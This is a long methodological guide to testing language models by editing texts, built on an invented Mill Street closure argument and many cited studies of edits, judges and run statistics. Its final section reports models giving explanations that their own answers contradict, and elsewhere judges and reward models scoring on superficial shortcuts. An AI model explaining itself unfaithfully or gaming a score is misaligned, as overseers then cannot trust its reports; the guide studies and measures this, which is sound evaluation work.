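| GPT-4o-mini (Dycke and Gurevych) | Research papers | About 2 minutes | About 5 minutes to map each paper |

GPT-4o-mini took less time to damage a whole research paper than a paid worker took to edit a film review. A prompted model is the only practical way to edit long documents at any scale, but somebody should read a sample of the edits, since about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's were not minimal. The model loses this advantage with short texts such as the Mill Street argument, which an editor could change by hand in less time than it takes to check a model's draft.

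### Asking a model to edit its own input

The tester can ask the model under test to write the edit. If the model recommends closing Mill Street, for example, the tester could ask it to change the briefing just enough that it would recommend keeping the street open. Researchers call the edited briefing a self-generated counterfactual.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small, complete sets of cases. In one set, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected its predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew which changes would reverse a prediction and which was the smallest. They then asked the model to edit a case so that its own prediction would change, and gave it the edited case in a new conversation.

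When the request didn't mention the size of the edit, the edits to the income cases reversed the prediction 97.14% of the time, averaged over seven models, but they were often much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to edit a house so that its own price prediction would rise above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, in 46% of cases.

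When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on the income cases fell to 36.30%, and most edits were too small. Across all three sets of cases, the models found the exact minimum only 14.9% of the time. The other models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1. The more capable models were not clearly better.

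Unstable predictions don't explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Newer models have overtaken all seven models and may do better at this task.

Ordinary text causes similar trouble. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave seven models tasks that included sentiment, decisions about people and school mathematics. In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds brownies until the weight triples, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then enough gummy worms to double the total, for a final weight of 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and it answered 26 when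 it solved the revised problem. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

On the mathematics problems, most models produced the target answer less than 10% of the time. The rate rose considerably when the original answer and the request for an edit stayed in the conversation. A tester should therefore try the edited text in a new conversation that doesn't reveal the target answer.

These results are about how well a model predicts its own behaviour, which is a different skill from rewriting a text. A model told to change 8% to 1% throughout a report doesn't have to predict how it would respond to the new version. But if it says it would oppose closing Mill Street once the rise in takings dropped below 5%, the tester should treat this as a guess and check it with rises just above and below 5%.

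## Checking that only the intended thing changed

When a rewriter changes "rose" to "fell" in the Mill Street argument, a program can instantly list the words that differ. It takes more work to find out how the change affects the surrounding sentences and the reader's understanding of the case.

### How big the edit is

The usual measure of size is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Take premise (1) and two rewritten versions:

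> Original: Shop takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures.
>
> Version A: Shop takings fell by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures.
>
> Version B: When two cities in the area shut comparable streets to cars, shops there took roughly 8% more money.

Version A is one word edit away from the original, while version B is 18 away, because producing B requires replacing all 13 words and inserting five more. Yet A reverses the premise, and B preserves its meaning.

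Measures of similar meaning try to correct for this. A model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a program compares the two lists of numbers, u and v, by the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This kind of measure will usually place version B close to the original. It is less reliable for version A, because models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "rose" and "fell" appear in similar contexts. A high score therefore doesn't show that a premise kept its meaning.

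Edit size is still useful for comparing drafts that make the same target change. If one draft reports the fall by changing one word and another changes nine, the editor should check whether the eight extra changes are needed. The editor can do this by restoring the changed words one at a time and keeping each restoration that leaves the target change intact, a step that MiCE skips.

### Sentences that depend on the edited one

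Suppose the argument again contains line (4), "so the shopkeepers will support the closure". If the editor changes "rose" to "fell" but leaves (4) alone, the text suggests that shopkeepers will welcome a loss. Changing (4) to "will oppose" fixes this but makes the edit larger.

Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) turned this problem into a task in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. They started with five-sentence stories. One worker replaced the second sentence with one that contradicted it, and another changed the last three sentences as little as possible so that the story made sense again. In one story, Alec buys his daughter lettered blocks, and she makes words with them. In the new version Alec can't afford blocks, so the worker had him make them himself. The last sentence, in which Alec is happy about her verbal ability, stayed the same.

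The researchers collected 29,849 rewritten endings and tested 14 variants of GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT. Raters scored the endings from 1 to 3 on several questions. The table also gives each writer's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences an ending shares with endings people wrote.

| Who wrote the ending | Keeps to the original plot | Respects the changed event | BLEU |
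|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.55 | 2.52 | 65 |
| GPT, trained on people's rewritten endings | 2.69 | 1.46 | 80 |
| GPT-2 (medium), trained only on ordinary stories | 1.79 | 2.07 | 4 |

The trained GPT had the highest BLEU score of any model and the lowest score for respecting the changed event. People keep most of the original ending, so a model can match their wording well by copying the original and ignoring the change. The GPT-2 model in the last row never saw the original ending and mostly wrote a new story. A third model had to rewrite a story about a boy who trips over another player in a soccer match so that it was about a boy learning the guitar. In its version, the boy trips over the guitar during the song, apologises to "the other person" and goes on to play the best song of his life.

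Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with the ratings for keeping the plot, but at −0.18 with the ratings for respecting the changed event. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, did slightly better on the second question, at 0.11. The models are long out of date, but the problem with the measures doesn't depend on the models, because an ending that ignores the change is the smallest possible edit.

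A language model can help to find the sentences that an edit has left behind. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories*, compared how probable each word of an ending is under the old and the new condition:

P(word | original condition) / P(word | new condition)

A high ratio marks a word that fits the old condition better. If Kelly no longer beats a video game, "happy" should probably become "sad". In a long report on Mill Street, the same ratio might pick out sentences like (4). It would probably also pick out the recommendation to close the street, which the editor wants to leave unchanged, so a person still has to check the list. The researchers also trained a model to judge whether an ending fits its condition. Its scores correlated with human ratings of coherence at 0.47, compared with 0.33 for BERTScore and 0.26 for BLEU.

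Philosophers have argued about a similar question. David Lewis proposed, roughly, that "if takings had fallen, the council would have dropped the plan" is true if the council drops the plan in the possible worlds most like ours where takings fell. Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war, although a world in which the mechanism fails and life goes on looks much more like ours. Lewis replied that similarity depends above all on avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature, and that rough resemblance in later events counts for little or nothing. Likewise, the closest version of a text seems to be one where the ordinary consequences of the change follow, even if that takes more words.

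For a short argument, the editor can often avoid the problem by deleting (4) from both versions. In a long document, the editor has to update the sentences that depend on the figure, and the tester should then report the outcome as the combined effect of changing the figure and those sentences.

### What readers infer

Readers also draw conclusions about things the text never mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this in political science, where researchers often change one detail of an imaginary scenario and compare people's answers. Let Z be 1 for one version of the scenario and 0 for the other, and let Bᵢ(Z) be what reader i believes about its background after reading version Z. The versions are information equivalent if

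Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every reader i

Calling an unnamed country a democracy breaks this condition. Democracies are more likely than other countries to be European and rich, so a sensible reader who learns that the country is a democracy will think it more likely to be in Europe. If the reader then opposes attacking it, the reason could be its government or its supposed location. Dafoe and colleagues expected readers to revise their beliefs about anything correlated with democracy in the real world.

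They tested this in 2015 with 3,080 Americans. The participants read about a country that would soon have a nuclear bomb, and said whether they would support a military attack on it. In half of the descriptions, the country was a democracy. The participants also answered ten background questions on topics such as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. The researchers call these placebo tests, because an edit that changed only the type of government should have no effect on the answers. Most of the questions were about the situation ten years earlier, so that participants would be less likely to treat the answers as results of democracy.

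With the basic description, the two groups differed on all ten questions. The researchers then tried three remedies.

| Remedy | What the participants read | Effect on background beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for abstraction | The situation is general and not about a specific country | Little or none |
| State the details | The country's military strength, trade and alliances | Smaller differences on these details and closely related ones, but still large differences on region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
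| Give an accidental cause | An officer shoots the president, who either survives, so that democracy lasts, or dies, so that the army takes over | Much smaller differences on most questions |

The third remedy works because readers have no reason to think that a bullet's path depends on a country's region or religion. It even produced smaller differences on trade and alliances than stating those details outright did.

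In this case the inferences had not created the main result. In every version, participants were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger with the assassination story. But the researchers could only learn this by running the checks.

An accidental cause can also bring problems. A president who survives a shooting may win sympathy, whatever the type of government. To test this, the researchers wrote another version where the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and got a similar estimate of democracy's effect. In a different experiment, participants read about a company that gave out free childcare places by lottery. Those who read that they had won still pictured the company somewhat differently from those who read that they had lost, perhaps because the winners assumed there were more places.

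Adding details can also make the problem worse. If the description puts the country in the Middle East, where religion and type of government are more closely linked than in the world as a whole, the word "democracy" may affect beliefs about religion even more. And a long list of details can describe a country that nobody finds believable.

In the Mill Street example, a reader told that takings fell in the other cities may infer a recession or badly designed closures. The editor can state in both versions that the local economy was steady. An accidental cause is hard to find for premise (1) but possible for premise (3). Changing premise (3) to say that the barriers are "not in the budget" suggests that the council is reluctant or short of money, since a council that budgets for barriers presumably wants the closure and can afford it. If both versions explain that two streets drew lots for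 one set of barriers, and only the result of the draw differs, readers have less reason to infer reluctance or a lack of money.

The participants were people, but language models learn from text about the same world, so an editor should expect them to make similar inferences. A tester can give a model the edited argument and ask whether the two cities were in recession. A separate conversation is best for this, so the question doesn't influence the model's advice.

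How much these inferences matter depends on what the tester wants to claim. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of presenting information from the effect of believing one particular thing while other beliefs stay fixed. A tester who claims only that the model's advice depends on the sentence about takings can count the inferences as part of the sentence's effect. To claim that the shops' earnings themselves affect the advice, the tester needs information equivalence, meaning that the edit leaves other beliefs unchanged, because the model may have inferred a recession and responded to that.

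### Other features of the wording

Two texts can also differ in ways unrelated to background beliefs. "Takings collapsed" reports the opposite of "takings rose", but it is also more dramatic. Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* shows that giving people one of two texts at random doesn't solve this problem. Random assignment makes the groups of readers alike, but the texts still differ in every feature that changes along with the intended one. Simply comparing the groups' responses gives the effect of the intended feature if the other features occur equally often with and without it, or if they don't affect the response.

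In an invented example, negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points. They also differ from other advertisements in how often they discuss policy, which affects turnout too. Simply comparing the two kinds of advertisement therefore gives an effect of 10.7 points, even though readers were randomly assigned to them.

Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each text. They used this method to test whether reading about a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong increases support for American help for protesters there. They wrote the statement about the commitment in 100 ways and combined it with other arguments, which gave 555,660 possible texts. The statement raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in 2019 and 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020.

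Dates from decades ago might have affected readers, and they may have appeared more often in texts with the statement. Because the wording varied, the researchers could mark which texts contained such dates and adjust for them after the experiment. The adjusted estimates were 4.7 and 2.5 points, so the dates made little difference. With only one text of each kind, the researchers would have had to run a new experiment.

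An editor could likewise write ten versions of the fall in takings and ten of the rise, some dry and some dramatic. If drama seems to matter, the tester can compare the dry versions of the fall with the dry versions of the rise. But some features are part of the target change. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for the gloomy tone of a negative advertisement, because the tone is part of what makes it negative. Similarly, a fall in takings is bad news for shopkeepers however calmly the editor words it.

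### Side effects of the rewriter

When a language model writes the edits, it may also make habitual changes that were not requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, even when told to change only one chosen feature. The paper studies which features of a text raise its score from a reward model, which scores language models' answers during training. If the rewriter also corrects errors, the score rises for a reason unrelated to the chosen feature.

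Their solution is to rewrite every text twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. The researchers then compare the two rewritten texts with each other and leave the original out. Let R be the score, let w be 1 if the original text y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that gives the feature the value w. The estimated effect for one text is

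if w = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if w = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over many texts is the estimated effect of the feature.

To check the method, the researchers chose a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is the plausible answer.

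The same happened across the whole set of reviews. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimates stayed near zero. They then measured several leading reward models with the double rewrite and found a much smaller effect of length than appears from simply comparing the scores of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly a product of such comparisons.

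The cancellation depends on two conditions. Write the score of each rewritten text as t + e, where t comes from the chosen feature and the content that stays fixed, and e comes from the side effects of rewriting. With the feature the score is t₁ + e₁, and without it t₀ + e₀, so the difference is

(t₁ − t₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

The second bracket averages to zero if the side effects are the same, on average, in both directions. This fails if the rewriter tends to add "disappointingly" when it reports a fall in takings but adds no comment when it reports a rise. Another one-sided effect is that "because" is awkward before "takings fell" but reads well before "takings rose".

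The other condition is that the two parts add up. Suppose the rewriter inserts "in 2009" into both versions. Readers of the version with a fall may blame the financial crisis and disregard the figure, while in the other version the date may make no difference or even make the rise more impressive. The side effect doesn't cancel, even though the inserted text is the same, because it affects the two versions differently. Arguments often break this condition, for the same reason that their premises often fail to add up. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if both conditions hold, but they present this only as evidence that it can work.

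The method also needs many texts. The researchers rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about $60, so chance differences between rewrites had little effect on the average. With a single argument about Mill Street, the editor would need several independent pairs of rewrites and would have to read them. Reading alone is a weaker safeguard. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, compared rewritten posts with the originals and inspected them by hand for bias. They found no significant bias, but a slight change repeated in every text is easy to miss when reading only a few.

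### Neutral edits as a baseline

A text that a model has rewritten twice is also a good neutral edit. It has the same content as the original and has been through the same rewriter, so any difference in how readers respond to it, beyond chance, must come from the rewriting. In the example with the typing errors, the neutral difference was 2 points, as large as the apparent effect of the vowel.

Suppose that changing "rose" to "fell" alters a model's advice in 30 of 100 attempts, and a neutral edit of the same sentence alters it in 12. The difference, 18 in 100, is a better estimate of the target change's effect than 30 in 100. But the subtraction works only if both edits have the same side effects. The same rewriter should therefore make both edits, and they should change about as many words in the same part of the text. If the target edit changed five passages of a report, the neutral edit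 should too.

Neutral edits, which are meant to leave a claim unchanged, are hard to write. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had three people check all the edits in their test of model judges on scientific claims. The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change a claim, but only 96 of the 190 neutral ones. Some of the neutral edits were supposed to lengthen a sentence without adding content, but the model that wrote them inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that isn't in the evidence. In the first batch of 46 such edits, the annotators thought 67% had changed how much was claimed.

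Three new versions of the prompt didn't stop this. The researchers then made a list of such phrases and had a program reject any edit that contained one, which brought the figure down to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. One thought it usually does, and the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. The annotators agreed almost completely about changes of format, formality and word order, so these edits are safer choices.

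### Who should check

The model judges in the same study were not good at noticing whether an edit had changed what it should. They graded how well each claim fitted its evidence, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts, setting the threshold so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the neutral edits. The table shows how often the seven judges changed their verdicts on average, with an example of each edit from Mill Street.

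| Edit | Mill Street illustration | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Wider scope** | | |
| Stronger quantifier | "some shops gained" → "all shops gained" | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring subject | "closures help shops" → "closures and parking charges help shops" | 44.5% |
| One observation made general | "takings rose" → "takings rise" | 35.8% |
| Larger population | "in two cities" → "in cities" | 29.9% |
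| **More confident claim** | | |
| Condition removed | "takings rise in summer" → "takings rise" | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | "rose" → "rose sharply" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may have raised takings" → "raised takings" | 21.0% |
| **Neutral** | | |
| Word order | "after the closures, takings rose" → "takings rose after the closures" | 8.4% |
| Formality | "takings rose" → "takings went up" | 5.3% |
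| Format | a sentence → a bullet point | 2.9% |

The judges did respond to scope: widening a claim changed their verdicts in 38% of cases, about seven times as often as neutral edits did. But they still missed most of these changes, and they detected only 26% of the edits that made a claim more confident. All seven judges detected scope changes more often than confidence changes, though for one of them the difference was tiny.

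Length doesn't explain this difference. The median change in sentence length was 5.0% for scope edits and 5.3% for confidence edits. The judges also gave slightly better grades to longer sentences, which should have made edits that widen the scope harder to catch, because those edits tend to lengthen a sentence.

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the changes to claims, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current models may do much better. The judges graded each claim without comparing it with the other version. An editor has both versions and can ask a model what differs, which is probably an easier task.

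A judge's good record on standard benchmarks is weak evidence that it can do this. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a benchmark prefers from features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public benchmarks, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of these benchmarks, RewardBench, keeps preferred answers no longer than rejected ones to try to prevent such shortcuts, so always choosing the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time. A judge can therefore gain some of its score without understanding what either answer means.

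The three annotators agreed on about 85% of the edits. They saw each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and judged only whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. People agree much less when the question is broad, as happened when the raters of the damaged research papers had to decide whether an edit had harmed a paper's soundness.

For Mill Street, the editor could ask two people who haven't seen the test plan whether takings rose or fell according to the text, by how much, and where. The first answer should differ between the versions and the other two should not. Checking that the other two stayed the same matters as much as checking that the first changed, and is easy to forget. CLOMO's automatic score checked whether the new premise fitted the edited argument, but not whether the old one had stopped fitting.

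## A worked example from argument to result

This section takes the Mill Street argument through every step, from mapping it to interpreting the result. The street, the sales figures and the model's answers are all invented.

### The map, the edit and the versions

On the map, two claims jointly support the closure: premise (1), that takings rose, and the unstated assumption that the streets in the two nearby cities resemble Mill Street. Premises (2) and (3) mostly answer objections, one about detours and the other about cost.

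The argument depends heavily on the assumption about resemblance. Yoshimura, Kumakoshi and colleagues (2021), in *Street Pedestrianization in Urban Districts*, used bank card data from 14 Spanish cities and found that shops in pedestrianised areas tended to sell more, though the gains were mostly in cafés and restaurants. Andersen, Fitch-Polse and Handy (2023), in *Were COVID pedestrian streets good for business?*, surveyed businesses in American cities that closed streets during the pandemic and found an average effect on revenue close to zero, with wide uncertainty. They also note that many earlier pedestrian streets in the United States failed because the cities around them were built for cars. A model that treats the resemblance as doubtful could therefore reasonably disregard the results from the two cities, whether they show a rise or a fall.

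The editor chooses the target change, "rose" to "fell", and writes down a direction label before the test: less support for closure. The editor lists the premises as facts, without "because", and ends with a question:

> (1) Shop takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures.
>
> (2) Detours would add about two minutes to a drive.
>
> (3) The barriers are already in the budget.
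>
> Should the city close Mill Street to cars? Answer yes or no.

The editor tells a language model to change only whether takings rose or fell, but the model also replaces "after" with "following". The editor could correct this by hand, but such changes are easy to miss in a long document, so this example keeps it. When the editor then tells the model to reverse its edit, it restores "rose" but leaves "following" in place. The same model also produces a neutral edit, changing "two nearby cities" to "two cities close by".

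The tester gives the model each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also used 30 runs when they renamed the parameters in the coding example.

| Version | Premise (1) | "Yes" out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shop takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures | 24 (80%) |
| Target edit | Shop takings fell by about 8% in two nearby cities following similar closures | 9 (30%) |
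| Neutral edit | Shop takings rose by about 8% in two cities close by after similar closures | 22 (73%) |
| Reversed edit | Shop takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities following similar closures | 21 (70%) |

The neutral edit should be about as large as the target edit, because larger rewordings change models' answers more often. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked a small model whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the model's answers, and those that changed 60% altered 14%. In the Mill Street example, the two edits are similar in size. The neutral edit has a small flaw, since it puts the word "close" into an argument about whether to close a street. "Two neighbouring cities" would have avoided that.

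### What each subtraction removes

Subtracting the target edit's result from the original's gives 80 − 30 = 50 points. This is the effect of replacing the whole text, so it includes the fall in takings, the switch to "following" and any tendency of the model to answer differently when somebody rewords the question.

We can estimate that last tendency from the neutral edit, which lowered the share of yes answers by about 7 points without changing what the premise means. Subtracting this from the 50-point drop after the target edit leaves 43 points, which is also the difference between the shares of yes answers after the two edits (73 − 30).

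This correction can remove an apparent effect. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Anyone who had tried only the first edit might have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

Asking the original question repeatedly is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. In another of their experiments, the effect was larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it was indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

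Subtracting the target edit from the reversed edit gives 70 − 30 = 40 points. Both versions contain "following", so its effect cancels if the word has the same effect beside "rose" as beside "fell". This applies Reber and colleagues' double rewrite to a single argument, so it removes only the off-target changes that both versions share.

The differences between 50, 43 and 40 don't show much. The original got only three more yes answers than the reversed edit, and a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

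### How much could be chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer yes to a question and then no to the same question a minute later. Thirty answers give only an estimate of how often it would say yes in the long run. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of yes answers to two versions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is

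SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the neutral and target edits this is

√[(0.733 × 0.267)/30 + (0.3 × 0.7)/30] ≈ 0.116

or 11.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 21 to 66 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but the drop could be much smaller or larger than 43.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this simple formula tends to understate uncertainty in small samples. In the extreme case, if a model said yes all 30 times to both versions, the formula would give a standard error of zero even though some uncertainty remained. They recommend Bayesian intervals and mention that Robert Newcombe's method also does better than the simple formula. Newcombe's method gives an interval of about 18 to 62 points here, so the conclusion stands. The choice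 of method matters less in larger samples. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* compared five methods on antibiotic trials and found only very small differences between them once each group had more than 100 cases.

More runs narrow the interval. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. With 200 runs per version, the standard error can therefore be at most

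√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

or 5 points, compared with almost 13 points for 30 runs. The 95% interval then extends at most about 10 points either side. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many runs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against switching the model to its least random setting to avoid the noise. With one-word answers, the model would then always give its most likely answer. If an edit lowered its probability of saying yes from 80% to 55%, it would still say yes every time to both versions, and the tester would see no effect.

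Extra runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only one argument. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's repeated answers from the noise that comes from which questions the test includes. With two hundred runs per version, the tester would learn a good deal about this argument but very little about how the model treats sales figures elsewhere. To learn that, the tester would need many arguments, each compared with its own edited version.

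### What the drop means

The model responds to premise (1) as expected. It recommends the closure less often when takings fall, and neither chance nor the rewording is likely to explain the difference.

The result doesn't show that the recommendation is right. Like the method of Yang and colleagues, by their own account, it measures sensitivity but not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. More runs wouldn't settle this either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects social scientists had already measured, with ten runs for each combination of model, policy and prompt. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. One of the hardest cases was a daycare centre that introduced fines for late pickup, after which more parents came late.

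The result also doesn't show that 43 points is the right amount. The argument contains no measure of how much takings should count, and a drop of 15 or 70 points would have matched the direction label equally well.

The size of the drop is also a poor measure of how much weight the model gives to takings. A minor consideration can change many of the model's answers if it finds the case evenly balanced, and a major one may change few if it already strongly favours closure. For example, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the person female consistently shifted the model away from "professor", but the model usually favoured one answer so strongly that swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

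### When the answers barely change

Suppose a second invented model answers yes 22 times to the neutral edit and 20 times to the target edit. The drop is about 7 points, with a 95% interval from −16 to 30. It would be wrong to report that takings don't affect this model's answers, because the data are also compatible with a drop of 30 points. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this error and explains that a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

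Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, describes ways to test for the absence of a meaningful effect. One is to set in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. A tester could choose 15 points, the largest shift that Karvonen and colleagues counted as no effect. If 200 runs of each version gave 146 yes answers before the edit and 142 after it, the drop would be 2 points and the interval would run from about −7 to 11. That would be good evidence that the edit made little difference to the answers, but there could still be several reasons for that.

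The model may have missed the edit. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included an altered version in which switching is wrong, and several models still recommended switching. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) similarly found that eleven models rarely adjusted their reasoning when a familiar puzzle changed slightly. Mill Street is not a famous puzzle, but arguments for car-free streets are common, and most include the claim that shops did well.

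The rest of the text may also be enough for a model to reach the conclusion. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied questions about long documents that state the relevant fact more than once. For 41% to 56% of the questions, hiding one copy left the answer unchanged, but hiding every copy changed it. Premises (2) and (3) aren't copies of premise (1), but being told that the detours are short and the barriers are paid for may be enough for a model that already tends to favour closures.

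Finally, the model may rely on what it learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that a model can often produce the same answer from memory after a tester removes a source. A model that knows of results like the Spanish ones might likewise treat the fall in takings as an exception or an error, possibly without saying so. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted answers the models had reliably got right. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those responses were much more likely to keep the remembered answer. Some models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so the tester should read the reasoning where it is available.

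Each explanation predicts a different outcome in a further test.

| Possible cause | Further test | Outcome that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Run both versions 200 times | A drop appears, and its interval excludes zero |
| Unnoticed edit | Show the edited text in a new conversation and ask whether takings rose or fell | The model answers "rose" |
| Other premises suffice | Delete (2) and (3) from both versions | "Fell" now lowers the share of yes answers |
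| Outside knowledge | Delete (1) as well, leaving only the question | The model says yes about as often as before |

The reading question also checks that the method can detect a change. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check by swapping a patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The swap changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of another's. However, a model that correctly answers a question about a fall may still give advice that doesn't account for the fall.

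Deleting premises (2) and (3) is the most useful further edit, because it separates the two explanations that more runs and a reading question can't distinguish. If the model is given only premise (1) and answers yes 20 times out of 30 with "rose" but 8 times out of 30 with "fell", the takings do affect its answers once the other premises are gone. If the two counts are still close, outside knowledge becomes the more likely explanation, and the tester can check this by asking the question with no premises.

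A high share of yes answers to the bare question could also reflect a preference for the word "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found the opposite preference in some models, which mostly answered "no" both when asked if an action was wise and when asked if it was unwise. The tester should therefore also ask whether the city should keep Mill Street open to cars. A model that favours the closure will answer "no" to that question.

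## Using edits to the case to test a model's explanation

In the Mill Street example, the editor decided what result to expect. When a model explains its advice, the tester can take the expected result from the explanation instead. Suppose a model writes that the city should close the street mainly because takings rose in two nearby cities. That explanation implies that the model would recommend the closure less often if takings had fallen. The tester changes "rose" to "fell" in the briefing and asks again. If the model recommends the closure as often as before, its explanation was misleading, whether or not the city should close the street.

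The test also works for moral questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which doesn't fit that principle.

GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, though, so the switch may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both answers and explanations vary between runs. Partly for this reason, it considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves.

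### From an explanation to a prediction

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict a model's answers to changed versions of a question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure it for explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

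The researchers had language models write new questions to go with each explanation. For yes-or-no questions, three people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Let C be the set of new questions for which it implies an answer. The two measures are:

precision = share of questions in C that the model answers as predicted

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions in C

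Precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the yes-or-no questions. As a check, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how convincing people found it (about 0.02).

Vague explanations are a problem for these measures. If a model's explanation is only that takings were "one factor among several", almost any response to a fall in takings would fit. Chen and colleagues dropped new questions when the explanation implied no answer to them, about 40% of the total, so an explanation that implies very little loses no precision. Generality doesn't fully correct for this, because it measures how varied the remaining questions are, not how many there are.

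People also disagree about what an explanation implies. One model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought the explanation predicted the model's answer about turtles and sharks, and others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespans for those animals.

Nobody can predict the exact words of a model's summary or advice, but an observer may be able to predict some features. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, an observer can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the Olympics will mention the ceremony. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into small pieces of information and checked how many of the predicted pieces appeared in its new answers.

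| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
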